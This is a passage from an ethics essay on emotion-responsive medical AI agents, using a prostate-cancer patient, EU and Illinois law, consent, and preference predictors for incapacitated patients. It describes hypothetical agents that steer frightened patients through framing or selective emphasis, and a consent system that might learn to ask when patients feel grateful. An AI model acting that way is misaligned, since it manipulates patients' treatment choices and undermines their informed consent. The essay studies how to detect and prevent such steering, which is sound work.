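The early studies of Watson measured how often its options included the treatment that cancer specialists had chosen. In one, according to Di Nucci and colleagues, they did in 96.4% of lung cancers and 81.0% of colon cancers, counting treatments that Watson marked only as worth considering. These figures measure agreement with specialists, not whether patients got treatment that suited them. In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes (2021) proposed a better measure from research on decision aids, which is whether patients' choices match their values.

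A hospital could use this measure to test an agent that responds to emotion. It would randomly assign men with low-risk prostate cancer to one of two agents. The adaptive agent would change its tone, pace or emphasis when a man seemed frightened. The plain agent would give the same facts and ask the same questions in a fixed order and wording. Because language models react to tone even without instructions to, the developers would have to write the plain agent's text about risks in advance.

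Suppose that 40 of 100 men choose surgery after using the plain agent, and 25 of 100 after using the adaptive one. Allen and colleagues point out that this difference doesn't prove steering, because good support ought to change some decisions. So the researchers also count how many men made an informed choice that matches their values. The table uses invented numbers to show two ways the trial could turn out.

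| Men out of 100 | Plain agent | Adaptive agent, if it helps | Adaptive agent, if it steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, fits his values | 15 | 15 | 8 |
| Surgery, doesn't fit | 25 | 10 | 17 |
| Another option, fits his values | 35 | 55 | 42 |
| Another option, doesn't fit | 25 | 20 | 33 |
| All who chose surgery | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| All whose choice fits | 50 | 70 | 50 |

In both outcomes, the number of operations falls by 15. If the agent helps, the fall comes entirely from men whom surgery didn't suit, and 20 more men end up with a choice that fits. If it steers, about half of the fall comes from men who had good reasons of their own for wanting surgery. The agent has changed 15 men's choices, but no more of them have what they wanted than before. A hospital that looked only at the number of operations, or at how calm the men felt, couldn't tell these two outcomes apart.

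The trial would have to be large. With 100 men in each group, a result of 50 against 50 would be compatible with a true rise or fall of about 14 points, so the agent might still have helped. Narrowing this to about 4 points would take about 1,200 men in each group. That total of about 2,400 is more than the ProtecT trial had, but a hospital could finish much sooner because it wouldn't have to wait 15 years for the result.

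The men should state their values before they talk to either agent. Otherwise an agent could talk a man into caring less about the cancer spreading, then recommend surveillance, and the researchers would record a perfect match between his values and his choice. But this rule can be unfair to a good agent. Alan may at first give leaking urine a low rating because he has never thought about it. If he learns what it involves during the conversation, raises the rating and chooses surveillance, his choice won't match his original values even though it is better informed.

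This problem has no perfect solution, because people form some of their values while deciding. The researchers could ask about values again a few weeks later, when the men are no longer using the agent. Allen and colleagues suggest also checking whether patients stick to their decisions, remember the important facts and can explain their choice in terms of their own priorities. These checks are harder for a steering agent to pass than a satisfaction question, since a man may be satisfied with a decision that somebody else made for him.

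The researchers could also tell each man afterwards how the agent had adapted to him, show him the plain version, and ask whether he would choose differently. This follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry's suggestion that a nudge limits someone's autonomy if she would reject it once she knew of it, and it would then stop working. If a man changed his mind, that would be strong evidence of steering, but keeping his choice would be weaker evidence that the agent hadn't steered him. In a study of end-of-life care, a default influenced people just as much after they learned that it had been set because defaults usually sway choices. They may have approved of the default, or they may have been unable to shake off its influence.

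### Reassurance, slowing down and selective emphasis

An agent can respond to Alan's fear by reassuring him, for example by writing that about 97 of every 100 men on monitoring had not died of prostate cancer after 15 years. If he believed that the tumour would kill him within a year, this corrects a mistake, and the trial should show more men making choices that fit. But if he is afraid of the cancer spreading, the statistic doesn't address his fear and may draw his attention away from a real risk. Fewer of the men with the best reason to want surgery might then choose it.

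The trial would miss some bad reassurance because it tests for steering by checking whether patients' choices match their values. An agent could tell Alan that his cancer will never spread, and he might still choose the treatment that suits him. The lie would be wrong even then, because he asked for the truth.

Dworkin's essay offers a reasonable argument for slowing Alan down. He thought that rational people, knowing that great fear or depression can overcome them, would agree to an enforced waiting period before some irreversible decisions, though not to a ban. He had suicide in mind, and compared it to the waiting period before a divorce. Surgery for prostate cancer is much less drastic than suicide, but it is also irreversible and can usually wait, so an agent has some reason to slow down a request for surgery more than a request for surveillance.

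But Alan has ten days before his appointment, and no surgeon will operate on him tonight. The least restrictive response is therefore to tell him that he has time and pass on his request straight away. The agent would need much stronger evidence than a frightened message to justify holding the request back until he calms down.

Alan could also set the rule himself. Dworkin discusses Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders because he knew what the Sirens' song would do to him. On a calm afternoon, Alan might tell the agent to check with him the next morning about anything he requests after midnight. The agent would be carrying out Alan's own decision, and he could cancel the rule at any appointment.

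If the hospital tests a delay, it should look closely at the men who initially wanted surgery, whose values favoured it, and who didn't have it. Some may have reconsidered, but others may have given up because the agent kept asking whether they were sure. An average for the whole group could hide those who gave up.

Selective emphasis is the hardest response to defend. People are more likely to choose an operation when they read that 90% of patients survive it than when they read that 10% die, although the two statements mean the same thing. An agent that tells frightened men about survival first and calm men about the cancer's spread first could steer two men with the same cancer and the same values to different treatments without telling either anything false.

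The reason for the emphasis matters. If Alan has said he fears spread most, an agent that leads with the spread figures is responding to what he told it, and he can see why. If the agent leads with the death rate because a classifier labelled him anxious, it has decided for him which fact should weigh most. A safer design would give everyone the same figures, state each risk both ways (3 in 100 die of the cancer, 97 don't), and adapt only the rest of the conversation, such as the length of the messages or an offer to stop for the night. The hospital would still have to test that design, because even a kind sentence before a table of risks may change how a frightened patient reads the table.

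## Who decides when the patient is able to choose

A hospital that tests its agent for steering has already decided that the agent may react to a patient's fear, perhaps without asking any patients. Arguments about whether patients, doctors or machines should be in charge are usually about who chooses the treatment. Somebody also decides whether software reads Alan's emotions at all, and somebody decides what the hospital may do with a reading. The same people have an interest in all three decisions, but their claims are not equally strong in each.

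| | Whether to read emotions | What to use a reading for | Which treatment to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | The emotions are his, and errors hurt him | He may accept a gentler tone but not a note in his record | He lives with the result |
| Clinician | Needs to know whether he can follow an explanation | Can act on an alert, and answers for his care | Knows the evidence and can decline to offer an unsuitable treatment |
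| Hospital | Buys the agent and chooses its settings | Controls which staff and systems see a reading | Decides which treatments it provides |
| Developer | Knows what the software detects and how often it errs | Builds the possible uses, and may want the data | Owes accurate information |
| Legislator | Can protect patients who feel unable to refuse | Can forbid particular uses | Sets the rules on consent |

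### Whether software reads Alan's emotions

Alan has the best claim to decide this. His urologist has a competing claim, because doctors notice fear without permission all the time, and one who couldn't tell that Alan had stopped listening would be a worse doctor. But a urologist who sees Alan's hands shake doesn't usually store a score for it, and she can also ask him how he feels. Her need to know justifies reading his emotions without permission only when asking won't work and the danger is serious.

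The developer often has the most control over this decision, though it has the weakest claim to it. If a company sells the agent with emotion labels on and nobody at the hospital changes the setting, the company has decided for every patient. The company does know how often the labels are wrong, and it should have to tell the others involved in the decision.

A patient like Alan, who depends on a hospital, is badly placed to bargain with it, but a law can set terms for all patients at once. However, a ban on AI agents weighing emotions would also bind patients who would like that help, such as a man who has trouble putting his feelings into words. It makes more sense for the law to set outer limits and require hospitals to offer patients a real choice within them.

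### What a reading may be used for

Alan can agree to let the agent read his emotions without agreeing to every use of that information. He might be glad if the agent wrote more gently when he was upset, but angry to find the word "anxious" in his medical record.

This matters more when several agents work together. Ranisch and Salloch describe a hypothetical patient with pelvic pain whose care is shared among agents, one acting as her general practitioner and others covering radiology, pathology, surgery, scheduling and insurance. Each agent works from what another has produced, so errors can build up. A label that a developer added to soften the agent's tone could reach the agent that books operations, which might then postpone Alan's operation until he seems calmer. Suppose half of the labels are wrong, as in the invented detector, and the booking agent mishandles a fifth of the correct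 ones. It would then handle only 40 of every 100 labelled patients properly.

The hospital connects the systems, so it has to prevent this. Clinicians should decide how to respond to an alert, within what Alan has allowed, since they know what help is available. The developer may want to keep the readings to improve its product. That could help later patients, which is a good reason to ask Alan about it separately.

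Other people in a patient's life complicate the question of who decides. *Rethinking Health Agents* (Chung, Xu and Pollack, 2026) describes a hypothetical 16-year-old, Alex, whose kidney disease calls for a strict low-salt diet. His doctor cares most about his kidneys, his parent about following the rules, and Alex about eating what his friends eat. He eats chips after practice and plays it down at home. His parent gets meal plans from a chatbot that has no information about the family's budget or tastes. The paper proposes an AI system that gathers everyone's information and goals into summaries they can all see.

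Such a summary might have revealed Alex's difficulty at the first appointment, but it might also have revealed something he wanted to keep from his parent. Alan's urologist could learn from a similar summary that Alan fears a change will go unnoticed, which would be useful, but also that he was crying at two in the morning, which he may not want anyone to know. If Alan could edit the summary before the agent sent it, he could share the useful part and keep the rest private.

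### Which treatment Alan has

Alan decides, within limits. He can refuse any treatment, and he can choose among those his clinicians consider reasonable, but he can't make a surgeon perform an operation she thinks would only harm him. If his hospital doesn't offer all three options, it should tell him where he can get the others, because an agent that leaves out radiotherapy when the hospital has no machine would be making part of his choice for him.

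Chung and colleagues want licensed clinicians and patients, not the AI system, to keep final authority over decisions, but this doesn't settle who decides when the clinician and the patient disagree. In Alex's case, they write that the clinician retains decision authority and the teenager retains agency. That may suit a 16-year-old boy, but for a competent adult like Alan it would bring back the arrangement that *Montgomery* ended. If a hospital promises that a human will always make the final decision, patients should ask whether that means them or the clinician.

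### The argument from superior skill

AI systems have become so good at some medical tasks that excluding them from the final decision needs a defence. The case for giving them more authority runs like this:

1. Whoever judges a medical question best should decide it.
2. AI systems now judge medical questions better than doctors do.
3. So AI systems should decide medical questions, including which treatment a patient has.

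The best evidence for premise 2 is a study that Microsoft published in the journal *Science* on 22 October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that its system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could consult reference materials. A hospital would send many such cases to specialists, who might do better. But MAI-DxO also led by 80% to 47% on more typical emergency cases, so lack of specialist knowledge can't explain the whole gap.

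Ranisch and Salloch think results of this kind unsettle the image of doctors as authoritative experts. They should do so for diagnosis, where a doctor who rejects such a system's conclusion now needs a good reason.

Alan's wishes have no bearing on whether his tumour has been graded correctly, but the right treatment for him depends partly on how bad he would find each outcome. In ProtecT, surgery lowered the chance of spread by 4.7 percentage points compared with monitoring and raised the chance of needing daily pads by about 11 points. If those were the only differences, surgery would suit Alan better as long as he thought spread was more than 2.3 times as bad as needing pads (11 divided by 4.7). An excellent diagnostician could estimate these two figures more accurately for Alan, but only he can say whether spread would be twice as bad for him as pads or ten times as bad.

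Better diagnosis can still make Alan's values matter less by turning a preference-sensitive decision into one with an obvious answer. Suppose an AI system found signs of a more aggressive tumour, and surgery would lower his risk of spread by 20 points instead of 4.7. The threshold would fall to 0.55, and surgery would suit anyone who thought spread was at least as bad as pads. His doctors might stop calling surveillance reasonable, though Alan could still refuse the operation.

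If Premise 1 were true, specialists could also operate without consent, since they have always been far better at diagnosis than nearly all their patients. They have no such right, so a machine doesn't gain the right to decide by being better at diagnosis than doctors. The study is evidence about whose advice Alan should trust.

Nobody has shown that an AI system can learn to predict what Alan values, let alone do so better than he can in a panic. In Basu's pilot, the models barely adjusted their advice even to values that patients had stated outright. A good prediction would still be a weak reason to let the system decide, because it is a poor substitute for asking a man who can answer. The agent might help Alan by using its prediction to ask him a question, for example by telling him that men who share his priorities often choose surveillance and asking what he thinks of that.

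An AI's superior skill changes what a clinician's review is for. Suppose a generalist checks MAI-DxO's diagnoses on 100 of the very hard cases and overrules 20 of them. If those 20 are typical, MAI-DxO would have been right in about 17 and the generalist in about 7, so the review would cut the number of correct diagnoses from 83 to about 74. Her review would help only if she could tell which diagnoses were wrong. But when a clinician reviews treatment advice, she can also check that Alan has understood his options and that the advice reflects what he said, and MAI-DxO's diagnostic accuracy has no bearing on whether she can do that.

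### Illinois: a ban for therapists

Legislators have begun to divide these decisions in quite different ways. In 2025 Illinois passed the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which covers services to diagnose, treat or improve mental or behavioural health. Licensed therapists may use AI for office work and some supporting tasks, such as keeping records, but they may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

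The Act restricts AI more tightly in detecting emotions than in planning treatment. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it, but there is no similar exception for detecting emotions. A therapist may not use such software even if the client wants it and the therapist would check every result. Legislators left treatment decisions to the therapist and client, but decided for them whether AI may be used to detect emotions.

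The Act's definition of "licensed professional" includes psychologists, social workers, counsellors, family therapists, certain psychiatric nurses and music therapists. It also includes any other professional the state authorises to provide therapy, "except for a physician". The ban on detecting emotions applies to licensed professionals, so it doesn't cover psychiatrists, who are physicians. If a social worker and a psychiatrist in the same clinic used emotion-detection software with the same client, only the social worker would break this rule. Read literally, the exclusion would also stop psychiatrists from conducting therapy, because the Act allows only licensed professionals to do so, though legislators can hardly have meant that.

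Alan's agent would fall outside the Act as long as it dealt with his cancer. It would come closer to being covered if the hospital offered it as a treatment for his anxiety. The Act counts reassurance and empathy in response to distress as therapeutic communication when someone offers them in a clinical setting to address a person's emotional concerns. Telling a frightened man that he has time to decide is at least similar to that kind of communication.

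The ban covers emotions detected by any means, including from words, which creates a problem for language models. A therapist may use AI to help prepare notes from a recorded session if the client consents in writing. But if the software writes that the client seemed anxious, it has arguably detected an emotion. The Act doesn't explain how a therapist can use AI for notes while preventing it from detecting emotions.

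### What counts as emotion recognition in the European Union

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines emotion reading more narrowly. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, an emotion recognition system is an AI system meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data, such as facial images, are personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

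Software that inferred fear from Alan's face, voice or pulse would count, but EmoMed would not when it derived its one-word label from a typed question. The examples in the European Commission's *Biometrics* include call-centre software that detects anger in customers' voices and a smart watch that tracks its wearer's mood, even if only the wearer sees the result. Other examples on the same page treat the way people press keys as biometric data, so software that inferred Alan's fear from how he typed, rather than what he typed, would probably count too.

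That leaves out text, the signal from which AI systems are most likely to learn something. The rules cover a voice model whose ratings of agitation barely match the speakers' own, but not a strong language model that works out from Alan's message what he dreads. Legislators had reasons to worry about biometric data, which people can't easily control, whereas Alan chooses his words. But he may not expect a hospital to judge his mental state from them and store the result.

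The EU AI Act doesn't count pain and fatigue as emotions, so software that looks for pain in the face of a patient on a breathing tube isn't emotion recognition. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points out that the distinction is a fine one, because software can mistake expressions of pain for emotion.

The think tank also describes a disagreement about what counts as biometric data. Under the EU's general data protection law, data are biometric only if they can identify a unique person. The Commission thinks the AI Act has no such condition, but according to one of the Act's recitals (explanatory notes that guide interpretation), the term should be interpreted in the light of data protection law. If a court applied the condition to the Act, many systems that read emotions without identifying anyone could fall outside the rules.

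### Whether a hospital may rank patients by how angry they look

Article 5(1)(f) of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 5*, bans AI systems that infer emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except those intended for medical or safety reasons. Some commentary reads the Act more broadly, as banning a hospital from scanning patients' faces and using apparent anger to decide how soon each one gets care.

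A hospital is a workplace for its staff but not for its patients. The Future of Privacy Forum discusses a similar case, in which a business reads its customers' emotions on premises where people also work. The ban doesn't apply to the customers, though the business must make sure it isn't tracking employees. By the same reasoning, Article 5(1)(f) bars a hospital from scanning its nurses' faces for anger but doesn't stop it from scanning Alan's.

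Hospitals don't need the medical exception to read patients' emotions, because the ban covers only work and education. The exception matters for staff and medical students, and even there the Commission reads it narrowly, as covering therapeutic uses of certified medical devices and not general monitoring for stress or burnout. Some people object that the exception exposes patients, who depend on the hospital. They are right that patients lack protection, but the main cause is the limited scope of the ban.

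Ranking patients by anger is still a bad idea, because people scowl for many reasons. The Act classes emotion recognition outside the banned areas as high-risk, so developers and users of these systems have extra duties. Laws on negligence or discrimination might forbid ranking patients this way.

### Manipulation, exploitation and medical treatment

Two other bans in Article 5 apply everywhere, including hospitals. One covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort a person's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The other covers systems that do this by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. According to the European Commission's *Recital 29*, the harm can be physical, psychological or financial, can build up over time, and does not have to be intentional.

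Alan's fear is not on the list of vulnerabilities. Unless his age or a disability made him easier to exploit, the exploitation ban probably wouldn't cover an agent that took advantage of his fear, so he would have to rely on the ban on manipulation. If his hospital instructed an agent to show anxious men the death rate first, to reduce the number of operations, that would come fairly close to banned manipulation. The men wouldn't know about the technique, and some would lose the treatment that suited them. But every figure they read would be accurate, and a court might doubt that the agent had manipulated anyone or that the harm was significant.

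A model that recommends surgery more often because a message includes the word "really" is less clearly covered by the ban, since nobody chose that effect as a technique. The developer may have an excuse if the cause was outside its control and not reasonably foreseeable. That excuse is weaker now that published tests have shown that models change their advice with a patient's tone.

Neither ban has an exception for medicine in the article itself, but under Recital 29 they should not affect lawful practices in medical treatment, such as psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation, when these follow the law and medical standards. The recital's example of such a standard is the explicit consent of the patient or a legal representative. A therapist who openly uses persuasion to help a depressed patient get out of bed is therefore unlikely to violate the bans. A hospital that adjusted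 its agent's emphasis without telling Alan would struggle to rely on this protection, because he had not consented to the adjustment.

Nobody knows how strictly authorities will apply these rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that, about a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them.

### The timetable

The EU planned to apply most of its AI Act from August 2026, but standards and national authorities weren't ready. The Commission proposed changes in late 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems.

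| Rule | Applies from | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation, exploitation, and emotion inference at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is in use | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

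The 2026 amendments also added two bans to Article 5, on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent and on those that produce child sexual abuse material, but left the ban on inferring emotions unchanged. Daws (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force* that the transparency rules did take effect on time.

In December 2026 a hospital in the EU will be allowed to read a patient's emotions from his voice if it tells him. The system's supplier will not have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, which include accuracy, documentation and human oversight, for another year. Systems already on the market when the requirements take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hospital that buys an emotion reader before the requirements take effect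 could therefore use it for years under lighter rules. Other laws still apply, including those on medical devices and data protection.

### What valid consent would require

The AI Act's transparency duty means Alan must be told about the emotion reader, but it doesn't give him a choice about its use. The Act defines informed consent only for people who take part in real-world tests of AI systems. They must agree freely, after learning everything relevant to their decision. Under the Act, someone who helps test an unfinished emotion reader therefore has a clearer right to refuse than a patient on whom the finished product is used.

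Data protection law may fill part of the gap. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority told Budapest Bank to stop using AI to analyse emotions in recorded voices. But a regulator usually acts after a complaint or an inspection, and Alan needs the choice before the agent analyses his emotions.

The Illinois Act defines consent better, although it applies the definition only to AI that works on recorded or transcribed therapy sessions. Consent must be a written agreement that is informed, specific and freely given, and the client can withdraw it. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count if they mix AI with unrelated matters, nor does closing a pop-up window or agreeing because of a deception. The client must also be told in writing what the particular AI tool is for. A hospital could adopt all of these rules now, without waiting for a law.

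For Alan, a specific notice might read:

> If you agree, our software will estimate from your messages whether you are very distressed. About half of its alerts are wrong. When it raises an alert, the agent will ask how you are and offer to contact a nurse. The estimate will never change the treatment advice, and we will delete it after your appointment. If you say no, you will get the same information just as quickly.

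The hospital would have to make sure every sentence was true, which would be hard for some of them. It would have to test the alerts on its own patients to know that half were wrong. To promise that the estimate never changes the advice, it would have to keep the estimate away from whatever part of the system writes the advice.

When the hospital asks also matters. If Alan is too frightened to take in a paragraph about treatment, he can't take in one asking for his consent either, so his consent is least reliable when a reading would be most useful. The hospital could ask him during the day, when it first offers the agent, and remind him of his answer when he logs in. It shouldn't let the agent word the request. Ranisch and Salloch mention systems that obtain patients' consent themselves, and a system that adapted to emotions might learn to ask when patients feel grateful and are more likely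 to agree.

Patients are free to refuse only if refusing doesn't put them at a real disadvantage. Alan shouldn't have to give a reason, because being asked for reasons helped wear down the fictional patient XY. He shouldn't wait longer or lose access to the agent, and nobody should record his refusal as a sign that he is difficult. He should be able to change his mind halfway through a conversation and have earlier readings deleted. A hospital can check much of this by comparing how quickly and fully the agent answers patients who refuse and patients who agree. If none of a thousand patients refuses, the hospital should find out whether they are content or didn't notice they had a choice.

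Patients can't easily refuse all emotion reading, because language models respond to tone even with the label and the alerts switched off. The hospital could offer Alan a version that first restates his message as a short list of facts and wishes, lets him correct it, and writes its advice from the list alone. Alan's plea to have the thing out of him might become "prefers to have the tumour removed", and he could add "because I'm afraid nobody will notice if it grows". Some of his tone would probably survive in the list, and the hospital should tell him so.

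Whatever Alan chooses, the agent should alert a person if he writes that he intends to kill himself, and the hospital should tell him in advance that it will.

Asking Alan how he feels requires a much simpler procedure. He can decline a question by not answering it, and he knows what he has disclosed because he typed it. If a hospital only wants to know whether he is frightened, and of what, it can ask him, and he need only consent to a conversation.

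## Who decides when the patient is not able to choose

Consent, correction and refusal protect only patients who can use them. Suppose Alan, at 74, has a severe stroke. He can no longer follow an explanation, a scan shows that his prostate cancer has grown, and he has left no instructions. Someone else has to decide whether he has treatment. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, report that a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack capacity when doctors need a key decision from them.

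Ethicists widely accept an order of standards for surrogates, the people who decide for patients without capacity. A surrogate should first look for the patient's own instructions, either in an advance directive, which is a written statement of the treatment someone would want or refuse, or in a conversation about future care. If there are none, the surrogate should use substituted judgement and choose what the patient would choose in this situation if he still had capacity. If nobody knows enough about him to do that, the surrogate should act in his best interests, which means choosing whatever would benefit him most.

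*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgement into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the surrogate ought to make the same decision. A better prediction helps only with the factual question. Alan's wife could be certain that he would have wanted radiotherapy and still doubt whether she should put a confused man through weeks of it.

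Countries differ on which standard comes first. Most American states tell surrogates to use substituted judgement. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act requires decisions to be made in the patient's best interests, but whoever decides must consider the patient's past and present wishes and feelings.

### How often surrogates get it wrong

Researchers test surrogates by asking a patient what he would want in an imagined situation, such as a coma, and separately asking the surrogate to predict his answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) drew on 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and in several studies doctors did worse than either.

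Surrogates can often agree with patients and still be poor at predicting their choices. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* tested 200 pairs of patients and surrogates on hypothetical strokes. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, 96% of pairs agreed. But nearly everyone wanted the drug, so pairing patients with surrogates at random would have produced about 95% agreement. Five patients would have refused the drug, and only one of their surrogates predicted that.

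Discussing end-of-life wishes beforehand seems to help surrogates less than one would hope. According to *I Wish I Knew*, these conversations may make surrogates less likely to say they don't know what the patient would want, without making them more accurate. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests one reason. Surrogates meant to follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put aside their own, and partners differed in how much risk they would accept.

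Some surrogates don't try to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mostly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. They may have failed at substituted judgement, or they may have thought best interests mattered more.

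### From a population model to a model of one person

Shalowitz and colleagues also tried predicting patients' wishes without knowing anything about the individual. Their rule was that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise doesn't. In the scenarios where they could compare the rule with surrogates, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%. The scenarios were fairly easy, but it is still remarkable that a generalization about Americans was as accurate as surrogates, such as a husband or daughter.

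In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into the patient preference predictor. They proposed a large survey that would record people's age, sex, religion and other characteristics along with the treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate what a particular incapacitated patient would have chosen. Funer and Hempeler describe three ways Rid and Wendler thought the estimate could be used. Doctors and surrogates could discuss it, it could be a default that a surrogate could set aside by objecting, or it could be a stronger default that gave way only to compelling reasons.

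Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, cite a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% wanted a patient preference predictor to play a part if an accident left them unable to decide. But many ethicists objected that it would treat a patient as an average member of the groups they belong to. Even if most women of a certain age and background would refuse a feeding tube, we would still know little about why a particular woman would.

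Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a version that answers this objection. They begin with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest, whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. Their predictor, the P4, would be a language model fine-tuned on S's own words. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of texts, so that its answers shift towards those texts while it keeps its general command of language.

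The texts could include emails, social media posts, medical records and answers to questions about treatment. Developers could train the model for longer on the medically relevant texts. The P4 would predict which treatment S would choose, how strongly she would want it and how much say she would want her family to have.

Nobody has finished and tested a P4 of this kind. The closest is a prototype by Georg Starke and colleagues that uses a different kind of machine learning. It predicted patients' preferences with up to 70.6% accuracy, about the same as surrogates.

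### Objections to the predictor

Funer and Hempeler argue that even a highly accurate prediction of a patient's choice is not the patient's decision. They draw on Buchanan and the philosopher Dan Brock, who held that a patient who signs an advance directive gives evidence of what he wants and also exercises his right to decide, as he does when he consents to an operation. When Alan was 62, a prediction that he would agree to surgery couldn't have replaced asking him, and it doesn't become consent because he has lost capacity.

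Proponents accept much of this. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a reply to published criticisms, presents the P4 as one source of evidence for surrogates, who would keep responsibility for the decision. Proponents had already pointed out that we don't demand deep understanding from people who report a patient's wishes. If a daughter says her father told her last month that he would refuse dialysis, doctors give that weight even if she doesn't know his reasons. This is a good answer to the objection that a predictor must grasp a patient's reasons to be useful, but it doesn't support letting the prediction decide, as Rid and Wendler's strong default nearly would.

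Another objection is that old data may not show settled values, because people present themselves selectively online and change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in unpredictable ways. Earp and colleagues correctly reply that advance directives and surrogates' memories also go out of date, and add that a P4 could include more recent material.

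Emotion makes this objection harder to answer. Alan's data would include the message he typed at two in the morning, twelve years earlier, saying he wanted the thing out of him. Earp and colleagues say a P4 should not reproduce choices that came from irrational fears or temporary emotional states. They give the example of a patient whose morbid fear of needles once kept him from agreeing to intravenous drugs. They would still give him the drugs if they fitted his deeper values.

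That is sensible for a fear of needles, but someone would have to decide which of a patient's fears were temporary and which expressed his deeper values. Philosophers and psychiatrists haven't agreed on how to tell them apart, even in patients they can talk to. Fine-tuning wouldn't solve this, since a model learns from a frightened sentence the same way it learns from a considered one.

Families might also give the prediction too much weight. Earp and colleagues report critics' worries that a worn-out family would find a direct answer hard to resist, and that a wife who disagreed with it would feel she had to prove her case. They reply that families could choose not to consult the P4, and that a disagreement might reveal that a surrogate was following his own interests. But a prediction is much harder to ignore once a family has read it. Earp and colleagues also warned in 2024 that language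 models sound confident whether or not their answers are well founded, and suggested that a P4 show its uncertainty.

In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a tool that predicts which treatment a patient would want, but the surrogates generally thought that they should determine how decisions were made. The other five wouldn't use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

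The proponents' case depends on future predictors being more accurate than surrogates, and they are too optimistic about this. They cite a study in which language models, given long interviews with 1,052 people, reproduced their survey answers about 85% as consistently as the people themselves did two weeks later. Earp and colleagues say that accuracy of around 85% would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% is relative to people's own consistency, so if people repeated 80% of their answers, the models would have matched only about 68%, the same as surrogates. The survey questions were also about social attitudes, which may be easier or harder to predict than wishes about a ventilator.

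### Retrieving what the patient said

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) can't serve its purpose. If a patient's messages show what he wanted, his family can read them. If they don't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from its general training, so it will predict what people in general would want while sounding like the patient. Nobody reading the answer could tell which had happened, because there is no reliable way to trace an answer back to particular messages.

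Her alternative is a search tool called the Patient Preference Retriever. A doctor would type a question and get back the patient's own words for and against the treatment, each with its date, source and a link. Her example is Alice, who spent most of her life in a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people. Alice recently began to doubt this, but told only one close friend. A P4 would probably repeat the view that fills most of her messages, while the retriever would show both views and who heard them.

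The retriever would suit Alan's case well. His wife might find the message in which he asked to have the tumour out, labelled as written at 2 a.m., ten days before his first appointment. Next to it might be a message from three years later, in which he told his brother he was glad he had waited. She could judge for herself how much of the first message came from shock.

It would also expose more private information. Alan's wife might see things he never meant her to see, and his friends' messages would be visible too. Marchegiani suggests that someone neutral, bound by confidentiality, could read the results first. The tool also does some of the interpreting itself. In Marchegiani's own example, it lists a remark that faith is a big part of who Alice is as a reason to continue treatment, although many religious people would refuse it.

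Her dilemma also leaves out a middle case, the patient who never mentioned life support but wrote many things slightly relevant to it. A model might combine these better than a tired relative could. Experiments would need to test this. Even if it did, the family could not check its reasoning in a particular case.

### Fifteen people and an agent that might speak for them

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) ran four workshops in Singapore where 15 people aged 41 to 68 tried preparing an AI agent, ACPAgent, to act as their proxy. Each participant told the agent which activities and goals of care mattered to them, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life.

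They then read five scenarios about a worsening illness. In each, they decided whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the attempt to restart a stopped heart, and gave their reasons before seeing the agent's recommendation and reasoning. They then said whether they agreed. The agent's instructions for the next scenario included their answers. Participants described this as training, but the underlying model, GPT-4o, didn't change.

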